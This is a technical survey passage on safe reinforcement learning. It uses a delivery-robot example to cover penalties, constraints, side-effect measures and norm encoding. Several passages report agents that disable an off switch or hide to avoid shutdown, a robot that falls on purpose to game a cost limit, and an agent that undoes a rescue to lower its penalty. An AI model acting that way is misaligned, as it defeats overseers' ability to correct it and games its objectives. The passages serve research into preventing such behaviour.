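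$$\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma} > r_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma} - K\,\frac{\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}$$

which rearranges to $K > (r_{\max} - r_{\min})/\gamma^H - r_{\max}$. The delay enters through $\gamma^H$, so the necessary penalty grows exponentially with it.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out the case of a single penalty paid at the moment of failure. They use the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. The top of the ramp is outside it. For a system without randomness, they prove that any penalty above the following threshold is enough:

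$$p^* = \left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}$$

Here $T$ is the maximum number of steps before failure once it is unavoidable, and $R_U$ is the highest reward per step on the way there. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for a step that leads outside the kernel, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest for a step that leads into it. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the lowest possible value is −10. The threshold is then about 55 if a crash takes up to 10 steps, and about 4,300 if it takes up to 50. A designer can therefore use a much smaller penalty by penalising the turn onto the ramp instead of the crash, if she knows where the ramp is.

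Above the threshold, every optimal policy is safe and is the best of the safe policies. Raising the penalty further doesn't change this. A penalty this large has the same effect as a ban, so it is sensible only if a ban would be. The robot that declined its job at 400 would also have declined it under a ban on crossing, since 0 is better than −10.

When every useful action carries some risk, a penalty can be too large. Suppose harm occurs on 1% of short trips and 0.1% of long ones, and doesn't end the run. The long route beats the short one when the penalty exceeds 4/0.009, or about 444. Above 12,000, even the long route has a negative expected value, so the robot declines the trip. The designer therefore has a wide range to choose from, between about 444 and 12,000.

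Massiani and colleagues also warn that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, even where the theory allows any large number.

Many current algorithms also reward the agent for keeping its behaviour random, which helps it explore. They maximise the return plus a temperature $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness. The optimal policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{q/\tau}$, where $q$ is the action's value. With a temperature of 2 and a penalty of 5 per crossing, crossing is worth 11, the long route 12 and the third option 0, so the robot usually takes the long route but still crosses on 38% of deliveries. A penalty of 20 cuts this to about 1 in 3,000, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

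Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that this holds in general, but that penalties can approximate the constrained problem arbitrarily closely. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most probable actions match those of the constrained solution. A designer can therefore train with randomness and have the finished robot always take its most probable action.

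An agent near a cliff has fewer safe actions, so it can collect less entropy there. In their experiments, the agents' preferred paths therefore moved further from the edge at higher temperatures and took longer to reach the goal. These paths were generally safer when the researchers added more noise to the actions than the agents had experienced in training.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

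A manager who can't say what an interruption is worth may still know how many she will put up with. The constrained Markov decision process lets her state this directly. It adds a cost function $c$ to the ordinary process, separate from the reward, and a limit $d$. The agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, discounted in the same way. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. When nobody can write the limits down, it is sometimes possible to infer them from what experts avoid.

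Suppose the long route again takes 8 steps, each crossing counts as 1 towards the limit, and the manager allows one crossing in ten deliveries, so $d = 0.1$. If the robot crosses on a fraction $x$ of deliveries, its expected return is $16x + 12(1-x) = 12 + 4x$. This rises with $x$, so the robot uses its whole allowance, crossing at random on 10% of deliveries for an expected return of 12.4.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to give violations a price after all, called a Lagrange multiplier, and let training find it. The combined objective for the robot is

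$$L(x, \lambda) = 12 + 4x - \lambda(x - 0.1)$$

The right multiplier is 4, which is also the number of points the robot would gain from each further crossing the manager allowed.

But with $\lambda = 4$ the terms in $x$ cancel, and the objective is 12.4 however often the robot crosses. With $\lambda = 3.9$ the robot always crosses, and with $\lambda = 4.1$ it never does, so no fixed penalty makes crossing 10% of the time the only optimal policy. *Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues, demonstrates this with a two-state example whose solution takes a risky action 10% of the time. Exactly one penalty makes that policy optimal, and it makes every other frequency equally good. This happens because an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, while the optimal policy for a constrained one may need to randomise to use up its allowance exactly.

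Training therefore adjusts the multiplier as it goes. After each round of policy training, the program measures the cost and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier goes up when the agent exceeds the limit and down when it stays below. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the robot finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round, taking the long route if there is a tie:

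| Rounds | Multiplier | Share of deliveries with a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0, 0.9, 1.8, 2.7, 3.6 | 100% |
| 6 to 11 | 4.5, falling to 4.0 | 0% |
| 12 | 3.9 | 100% |
| 13 to 21 | 4.8, falling to 4.0 | 0% |
| 22 | 3.9 | 100% |

From round 12 on, the robot crosses in one round out of ten, so its long-run average is exactly what the manager asked for, but no single round's policy matches that average. If training stops after round 21, the robot never crosses, and if it stops after round 22, the robot always does. The designer can recover the mixture by saving the policies from one full cycle and picking one at random for each delivery. The table also shows constant violations in the first five rounds, while the multiplier is still climbing, which would matter in a real corridor but not in a simulator.

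A limit suits requirements that circumstances shouldn't override, but it works badly for norms that have exceptions. If the long route grows to 30 steps, the robot with this limit crosses on 10% of deliveries and declines the other 90%, for an average return of 1.6. With a penalty of 5 instead, it would cross every time, which the people in the corridor would probably prefer.

### Penalties and limits in experiments

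In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must, for example, reach a goal while avoiding hazards. It became the standard test for this kind of algorithm. According to Massiani and colleagues, penalty methods found useful policies there that satisfied the constraints, and outperformed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that enforces the limit within each policy update. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, cite the same benchmark as evidence that simple gradient methods can match or beat algorithms like CPO, which need computationally intensive matrix calculations. The successful methods in the benchmark adjusted their multipliers during training, so the result provides little evidence about a penalty that a designer picks once.

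Nangue Tasse and colleagues object that work on constrained methods usually sets a large cost limit, such as 25, which gives an agent no reason to aim for zero. In their Safety Gym tests, agents with the estimated Minmax penalty learned safer policies than the baselines and still reached their goals when they could do so safely. Their returns were lower, partly because the agents were also rewarded for moving towards the goal, even when that meant moving towards a hazard. The comparison favours the Minmax approach, because touching a hazard ended the run and every hazard counted as equally bad. A designer who wants a robot to break a vase rather than injure a person needs penalties of different sizes.

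More recent work tries to get rid of the swings in the table above. Belouadah and colleagues describe two weaknesses of existing methods. A fixed penalty needs careful tuning, and otherwise gives either timid policies or persistent violations. A multiplier lags behind the policy, so it is too low while the agent is violating the limit and too high afterwards. Their algorithm adds a correction that applies only while the agent exceeds the limit. The effective multiplier is

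$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \kappa\,\frac{\max(0,\,g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $g$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, $\nabla g$ is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, $\kappa$ is a strength between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The correction is stronger where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy, and gentler where a small change could overshoot.

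Let the crossing rate be the robot's only parameter, so that the gradient is 1, and set $\kappa = 1$. The first four rounds are unchanged. In round 5 the multiplier is 3.6, and the correction brings the total to 4 when the robot crosses on 50% of deliveries, so the robot settles at that rate. The multiplier then rises to 4.0, and the crossing rate stays between 0 and 20%. In this example, the correction hardly shortens the first phase but removes nearly all of the later swing.

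In simulated navigation and locomotion, Belouadah and colleagues report that their algorithm regained safety faster than leading multiplier and penalty methods and earned higher returns within the limit. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) also avoids abrupt corrections, by making the policy safer in small increments.

Tuning can't remove one obstacle to reaching zero violations. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, point out that a safer policy produces fewer examples of violations, which makes the agent's estimate of what is safe less accurate, and this makes the policy less safe. If the robot with a 1% chance of harm crossed on one in ten deliveries, it would see an accident only about once in 1,000 deliveries, so it would have very little data about the accidents it has to avoid.

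### Limits on averages and rare disasters

An agent that maximises return will use whatever allowance a limit gives it, sometimes in ways nobody intended. Suppose the robot at the staircase now has only the 30-step corridor open and cannot decline a delivery. The manager knows that accidents happen, so she sets no penalty and allows one fall in ten deliveries. A delivery returns −10 and a fall returns −1, so the robot falls on purpose in exactly 10% of runs, which raises its average return from −10 to −9.1. She can remove this incentive by having the robot maximise the average return of its safe runs only, since a fall then no longer improves the score.

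An expected cost also treats many small harms as equivalent to one large one. If an interruption costs 1, a serious injury costs 100 and the limit is 0.1 per delivery, the robot may interrupt one conversation in every ten deliveries or seriously injure one person in every thousand. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) makes this objection to constrained Markov decision processes in general. The limit applies to an average over runs, so it can permit rare catastrophes on individual runs.

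One response is to limit the cost of the worst runs. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the 1% level is the average cost of the worst 1% of runs. If the first robot causes one injury in 1,000 deliveries, its worst ten would be the injury and nine uneventful trips, with an average cost of 10. For the robot that only interrupts people, the worst ten cost 1 each, so the average is 1. A CVaR limit of 2 rules out the first robot and allows the second, although both have the same expected cost.

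This is an improvement, but Oh and colleagues note that such measures still generally permit failures on individual runs. If the injury rate falls to one in 10,000, the CVaR drops to 1, which the limit allows. A manager who thinks no number of parcels makes up for an injury would not be satisfied.

Oh and colleagues instead require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. They enforce this with a safety filter, a separate program that checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that would lead to a state where failure may become unavoidable. They prove that an agent trained with a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when necessary, never fails during training and can eventually do as well as the best safe policy. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, they observed no violations during training, and the trained agents performed as well as or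 better than agents without a filter.

The filter has to stay in place after training. If it replaces "short" with "long" whenever people are talking, both choices return 12, so the reward doesn't teach the robot which one is polite. Without the filter, the robot might walk between the people. The proof also assumes that the designers have specified every failure state in advance and that the filter can identify exactly which actions avoid those states. If nobody listed knocking over the vase on the corner table as a failure state, the filter won't prevent it.

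## Penalising side effects that nobody listed

A delivery robot could damage thousands of things, such as a vase on a corner table, and nobody can list them all. Designers usually add a penalty after each accident, which is slow and does nothing about damage that nobody has foreseen or noticed.

Some researchers have therefore tried penalising change in general and letting the task reward pay for the changes that the task needs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent the reward

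$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the present state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. A ban on irreversible actions would stop an agent from making omelettes, however large the reward, because it would have to break eggs. A penalty lets the agent break eggs when the reward for the omelette is large enough, but still deters it from walking through a vase to save a few steps.

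### Two ways to measure change

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum at the first irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead. In a world without randomness, the reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is $\gamma_r^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps on the quickest route and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. If there is no route, it is 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

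$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S}\max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

Take a room of four cells in a square. The robot stands at the top left and a vase stands at the top right. If the robot enters the vase's cell, the vase breaks for good. The room has seven possible states, three with the vase intact and four with it broken. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the robot's first action changes their reachability as follows:

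| State to reach | Robot stays put | Robot moves down | Robot moves right and breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact, robot top left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Vase intact, robot bottom left | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase intact, robot bottom right | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Vase broken, robot top right | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Vase broken, robot top left | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Vase broken, robot bottom right | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
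| Vase broken, robot bottom left | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0 | 0.061 | 0.387 |

The step down incurs a small penalty because it puts some states further away. Without discounting, it would incur no penalty, and the penalty for breaking the vase would be 3/7, or about 0.43. If the parcel has to go to the bottom right corner, both routes take two steps, so any positive penalty weight makes the robot go around the vase.

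Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, expect designers to get the reward wrong at first and correct it later. They want the agent to keep its ability to pursue whatever the corrected reward turns out to be. Nobody knows that reward yet, so their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions as stand-ins. The agent trains on

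$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could get on auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$. Suppose each of the room's seven states is an auxiliary goal worth 1 point on arrival. The $Q$ values are then the entries in the table. The differences add up to 0.61 for the step down and 3.07 for the vase, and dividing by 5.96 gives penalties of 0.10 and 0.52. In practice the auxiliary rewards can be random, and in one of their gridworlds Turner and colleagues found that five were enough.

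AUP penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. If a supervisor is about to switch the agent off and it hides, it becomes better able to pursue every auxiliary goal than it would be when switched off. A measure that counts only losses would not penalise hiding. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about improvements.

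### Choosing the baseline

Using the starting state as the baseline, which is the obvious choice, makes the agent responsible for everything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent loses points when the dish is eaten, because eating is irreversible, so it learns to take the dish off the belt.

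An inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that will break if it stays on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt. A delivery robot that kept running after a delivery might likewise collect its 20 points and then carry the parcel away again.

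The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. It penalises the agent once for each change, and the agent gains nothing by undoing it. However, this baseline can understate delayed effects. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a robot will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step spent switched on. With $\gamma = 0.996$, disabling the switch on the first step is worth 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the robot could still disable the switch on the next step. The comparison therefore gives a difference of 1, although the difference between staying on and being off is 250. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates doing nothing for many steps after each of the two options and compares the results.

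Rollouts don't prevent every side effect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to open its front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the agent leaves the door open because closing it wouldn't reduce the penalty.

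They therefore recommend going back to a baseline that runs from the start, under which the agent does close the door. But closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent, so a baseline that encourages one will tend to encourage the other, unless the task reward depends on the rescue lasting.

Doing nothing can also be a bad default. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so an agent whose effects are compared with that outcome is not penalised for spilling coffee on the seats. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that such an agent may treat letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive choice.

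### Gridworlds and SafeLife

The early experiments used gridworlds with one possible side effect each. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. In the 2018 tests, a penalty for losing access to the baseline state failed there with all three baselines, while relative reachability and attainable utility came close to the best possible score. However, Krakovna and colleagues chose each penalty weight by its score on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted, and the designer of a real robot has no such measure.

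Turner and colleagues compared variants of AUP on five gridworlds. The full method, with stepwise baseline and rollouts, passed all five. The version that penalised only losses disabled the off switch, the version with a starting-state baseline stopped a pallet on its way to a person, and the version with an inaction baseline put the rescued vase back. Relative reachability failed two of the five, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass if it used the same baseline and also penalised gains. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the effects of those two choices than about which measure is better.

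In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested a reward for remaining able to reach random future goals, counting only goals that would also be reachable if the agent had done nothing. In a deterministic world, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. On a puzzle with two coins and two boxes, an agent without the reward caused 2 side effects per episode, and an exact version of the method caused none. With three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory. A neural-network approximation ran on both puzzles and caused 0.53 side effects per episode with two boxes and 1.04 with three.

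Wainwright and Eckersley based a harder test, SafeLife, on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for creating or removing patterns, and the reward does not depend on what happens to the green patterns nearby. A safety score compares the green cells after the run with where they would have been without the agent.

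Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In static environments, it reduced side effects somewhat but also hurt task performance. On the creation task, a weight of 1 cut side effects from 35% to 21% of the possible maximum and task performance from 48% to 42%. Where cells appeared at random, the penalty made results worse. On one removal task, a weight of 0.5 raised the disruption of randomly growing yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agents destroyed new growth to restore the starting state. On a navigation task, a weight of only 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7% without making the agents any safer.

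*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied AUP with a single auxiliary reward that a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares the AUP agent with one trained without a penalty.

| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
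| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. They arise partly because AUP gives only a small penalty for anything the agent can undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most $k$ steps, the states' values under any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 differ by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. With SafeLife's discount of 0.97, this bound is 1.97 for two steps, whereas an irreversible change can alter a value by up to 33.

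However, Turner and colleagues tested the agents only on the levels used for training. The crude starting-state penalty led to fewer side effects than AUP on two of the still tasks, although it earned less reward. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one unexpectedly made the results worse, and the agent stopped moving when the penalty weight was large enough. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) instead used SafeLife's own side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that could carry over to other tasks.

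### Work since 2025

General side-effect measures have not been used much beyond such settings. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) attributes this to the measures' need for observable states, since advanced agents work in open-ended environments that nobody can fully observe.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) loosens AUP's requirements by replacing the $Q$ values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting $\lambda$ while the system runs. The adjustment uses conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques for controlling error rates, and comes with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This calibration presumably needs somebody to recognise undesirable outcomes when they happen, so the guarantee may not cover damage that nobody notices. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but counts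 only negative changes, the choice that failed the off-switch test in 2019.

Tests on language-model agents mostly concern particular harms. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do favours for one another that can damage an absent team's work. When the researchers penalised that damage specifically, the share of what they call trap favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the rate of favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. So even a penalty aimed at one named harm suppressed some help. *HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to the problem of side effects that nobody listed, because it measures whether an agent will spend fuel to avoid killing animals when its task never mentions them.

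### Reading preferences from the state of a room

A robot that arrives in a tidy office can learn something from the fact that it is tidy. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, treat the state $s_0$ in which the robot starts as the result of people's earlier choices. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights $\theta$, and that better actions are more likely. The algorithm then looks for the weights that make the observed state most probable, adding up every past $\tau$ that could have led to it:

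$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that needs only the result of people's behaviour, not a record of it. As a simplified example, suppose people have walked past the vase ten times. Somebody who didn't care about it would break it on 20% of passes, and somebody careful on 1%. The vase would survive all ten passes with probability 0.11 if people didn't care and 0.90 if they were careful, so finding it intact favours the careful explanation by about 8 to 1. If nobody went near the vase, it would survive either way, and the robot would learn nothing about whether people care about it.

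Both effects appeared in the experiments. The algorithm avoided a vase that the person must have walked around but broke one far from the person's path, while relative reachability left both intact. When the algorithm wasn't given the person's starting position, its inference covered more possible pasts, and it avoided the distant vase too.

The algorithm had an advantage when people wanted the environment to change. In one gridworld, a toy train stops unless somebody gives it a fresh battery, and the starting state shows one battery gone and the train running. The algorithm inferred that the train should keep running, so the agent delivered the other battery, even when the task reward didn't include the train. Relative reachability penalised using up the battery, so the agent let the train stop. In another gridworld, with no task reward, the starting state had apples in a basket, and the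 algorithm inferred that the agent should keep picking them.

Shah and colleagues point out that this last ability may be unwelcome, because a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one somebody gave it. The method also needed hand-written features and a known model of the environment, and it can't infer preferences that people did nothing to satisfy, such as a preference for oxygen in the air. Krakovna and colleagues expected it to interfere with natural changes, because it relies on the starting state. It correctly treated the moving train's position as irrelevant and did not interfere with it, but one toy example is little evidence. A later version, in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), behaved the same way on these gridworlds.

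### Harmful changes and wanted ones

Shah and colleagues object that general penalties apply to every irreversible effect, including those that people want. The four-cell room shows that this is true of relative reachability. If we replace the vase with a puddle that somebody could slip on, and let the robot mop it up for good by driving over it, the states and moves stay the same. The penalty for drying the floor is therefore 0.387, the same as for breaking the vase. The formula contains only distances between states, so it can't account for whether anybody likes those states.

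A task reward can make up for this if it includes the wanted change. If the building manager offers 5 points for mopping, the robot will mop at any penalty weight below about 13. The objection matters most when the reward omits a wanted change, as it did with the batteries. The robot then leaves things as they are, and people can often make the change themselves later, but they can't reverse damage such as a broken vase.

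To add the missing information, Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting states by how much people value them, and Turner and colleagues propose auxiliary goals from related jobs, such as cleaning or handling vases. Both would probably help, but designers would again have to list some of what matters. AUP would also still penalise improvements.

Side-effect penalties can also miss breaches of social norms, because rudeness often has no lasting effect. When the delivery robot passes between two people talking, they pause and then carry on. A minute later, every state is as easy to reach as if the robot had gone around them, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of zero. The penalty would register the interruption only if someone had made the state keep a permanent record of it, which would already amount to listing the norm.

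## Writing social norms with exceptions, conflicts and priorities into the objective

Suppose the building manager does list the norm, and the robot loses points for entering the cell between two people talking. If the penalty is fixed, it still applies during a fire alarm, when the norm has an exception. If the parcel is a defibrillator, a norm against delaying help conflicts with this one and should take priority. A staircase is simpler to handle because falling down it is bad whatever happened beforehand.

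Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has a notation for such cases. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, writes $\mathbf{F}(p \mid q)$ for "$p$ is forbidden when $q$ holds", and uses $\mathbf{O}$ for obligations and $\mathbf{P}$ for permissions. The robot's norm is $\mathbf{F}(\text{between} \mid \text{talking})$. The permission $\mathbf{P}(\text{between} \mid \text{alarm})$ creates an exception that defeats the norm when the alarm rings. A robot that then passes between the speakers fails to comply with the norm but doesn't violate it.

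Norms also need rules that define their terms. For example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing, unless the person is the manager. Someone has to write these rules too. A robot with the right norm about conversations will still be rude if its definition of "conversation" is poor.

### What a reward for single steps cannot express

An ordinary reward function depends on one step at a time. In 2021, David Abel and colleagues studied tasks given as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of runs, and proved that each kind includes tasks that no such function can express.

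In one of their examples, an agent must always go in the same direction, but either direction will do. For instance, a robot might patrol a square block with corners A, B, C and D. People can get used to a robot that always goes clockwise or always anticlockwise, but one that keeps turning back is a nuisance.

The patrol has eight possible steps, four in each direction. Suppose a lap earns 4 points either way, so the eight steps together are worth 8. The robot could also shuttle between A and B, B and C, C and D, or D and A. These four shuttles use each of the eight steps exactly once, so they are also worth 8 in total, which averages 2 points per round trip, or 1 per step, the same as a lap. However the designer divides up the points, at least one shuttle earns at least as many points per step as circling. The result is the same with discounting, because if both laps are optimal, both directions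 are optimal at every corner, and so is any mixture of them.

The designer can't penalise turning back because whether a step turns back depends on where the robot came from. Going from B to A is fine for a robot that came from C but wrong for one that came from A. Abel and colleagues also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists, though these need a model of the environment.

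Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found further limits in 2023. They studied aims that combine several objectives, aims that are sensitive to risk, and modal aims, which concern what the agent could do. For each class, they worked out when a single-step reward can rank policies the same way the aim does, and found that for most aims it cannot.

With several objectives, the ranking of policies has to come from a weighted sum. A weighted sum can't represent the preferences of a manager who cares most about the worse-served of two floors. Suppose one policy makes 10 deliveries to the first floor and none to the second, another does the reverse, and a third makes 4 to each. She prefers the third, but for any weights that add up to 1, it scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more.

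Ordinary rewards also can't express most preferences for accepting a lower average to avoid bad runs. One modal aim is that the robot should always be *able* to return to its charger, whether or not it does. A designer who knows the building can penalise cells the robot can't get back from, but has to redo this whenever the building changes.

These results concern the ranking of all policies. It is easier to ensure only that the best policy ranks first, so in one known environment a large enough penalty can often replace a strict priority.

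### Adding memory to the state

The usual reply to Abel's example is to give the agent a memory. In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines, which are small automata that run alongside the environment. The machine changes its own state when certain events happen, and the reward depends on that state as well as on the agent's step. Three states are enough for the patrol:

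| Machine's state | Robot goes clockwise | Robot goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| No direction yet | +1, switch to "clockwise" | +1, switch to "anticlockwise" |
| Clockwise | +1 | −1 |
| Anticlockwise | −1 | +1 |

A lap still earns 4 points in either direction, but shuttling between A and B now earns 1 − 1 = 0 per round trip. The agent learns on 12 pairs of corner and machine state instead of 4 corners. The reward depends on single steps again when defined on these pairs, so Q-learning works as before.

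Temporal logic is a more compact way to write such requirements. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so a shop's rule becomes "no leaving until paid". Standard software can translate many such formulas into automata. But each added norm multiplies the number of possible memory states, so twelve norms with three states each have 531,441 combinations for every position of the robot, although many may never occur.

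Memory doesn't remove the other limits. Whether the robot treats two floors fairly on average depends on many runs, so it can't be determined from the history of one.

### Turning norms into reward terms

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, generated rewards automatically from written norms. Their simulated robot had to take a pack of batteries, pay at the till and, in the harder version, leave by the door. A program checks the run so far against each norm and marks the norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral. "Take the goods before paying" is neutral at the start and becomes violated if the robot pays without the goods. The robot's inputs include flags that record what it has already done.

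The simplest reward gives the robot 1 point once it has fulfilled every norm. When the shop had 13 items, only one of ten training runs succeeded with this reward. Tomic and colleagues therefore also rewarded each norm separately. The harder version had five norms, so the robot got 0.2 points for each and another point for fulfilling them all.

Separate rewards for each norm can trap the agent in a local optimum. A robot that pays first, then takes the batteries and leaves breaks one norm about order but fulfils the other four, so it gets 0.8 points. Because it already gets some reward, it may never discover the order that yields nearly 2. Stopping all further norm rewards after a violation limited this robot to at most 0.2. Ending the episode at the violation worked slightly better. Both rules improved learning, although 4 million steps were still too few for some runs.

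The results were best when the robot's inputs described only the roles in the norm, such as "goods" and "place of payment", rather than every object in the shop. This cut the inputs from 162 numbers to 39. It also meant that when Tomic and colleagues changed the goods to a drill, the robot bought it without retraining. However, the scheme gives every norm equal value and cannot rank them when they conflict.

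Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin's ethics shaping, published in 2018, learns norms from human behaviour instead of having designers write them down. It assumes that most human behaviour is ethical whatever the person's goal is. The method estimates how often people choose each action in a situation, then gives the agent a bonus for actions that people strongly favour and a penalty for actions they hardly ever take. Unlike potential-based shaping, these bonuses and penalties can change the optimal policy, which is necessary if the task reward favours rudeness. The assumption is easy to apply but risky, because if most people in the office cut between speakers when they are in a hurry, the robot will learn to do that as well.

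### Ranking norms above the task

Alcaraz objects to putting violations and task rewards in one sum, because if rewards are unbounded, the reward for a violation may outweigh the penalty. Emery Neufeld's norm-guided agent instead keeps two tables of estimates, $Q_R$ for expected task reward and $Q_V$ for expected violations, which are recorded as negative numbers. In its strict form, the agent first discards every action that doesn't minimise violations, then picks the remaining action with the highest task reward. At the fork, the short route has a $Q_V$ of −1, while the long route and declining both have 0. The robot therefore discards the short route, then chooses the long route because it earns 12 points and declining earns 0.

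Alcaraz adds that the violation table shouldn't discount the future when runs are finite, because discounting makes a violation that is certain to happen later look smaller than it is.

This ordering makes every norm in force absolute whenever the robot can comply with it. If the long route grows to 30 steps, the robot declines the job, as it would under a ban, unless the manager adds an exception to the norm for very long detours.

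Counting violations also handles conflicts poorly. Suppose the robot is carrying the defibrillator and the short route now passes through two conversations. Taking that route violates the norm against interrupting two times, while going around violates the norm against delaying help once, so a robot that minimises the count goes around. If a delay has a weight of 10 and an interruption a weight of 1, it takes the short route. Alcaraz suggests either such weights or a separate table for each norm, with the norms ranked. With weights, many small violations can outweigh one serious violation, which a strict ranking never allows.

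In 2021, Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues showed how to get a strict priority from a weighted sum after all. Their method calculates a weight for the ethical reward that makes every optimal policy as ethical as possible and, among those policies, the best at the task. Suppose a robot has three routes, with two, one and no interruptions, which return 16, 13 and 8 points:

| Weight per interruption | Two interruptions | One interruption | No interruptions | Best route |
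|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 8 | Two interruptions |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 8 | One interruption |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 8 | No interruptions |

The weight must exceed 5. Comparing only the rudest and politest routes would make 4 seem enough, so the method has to consider every policy that could be best at some weight. It also requires knowledge of the environment, and a weight that is right for one building may be too small in another.

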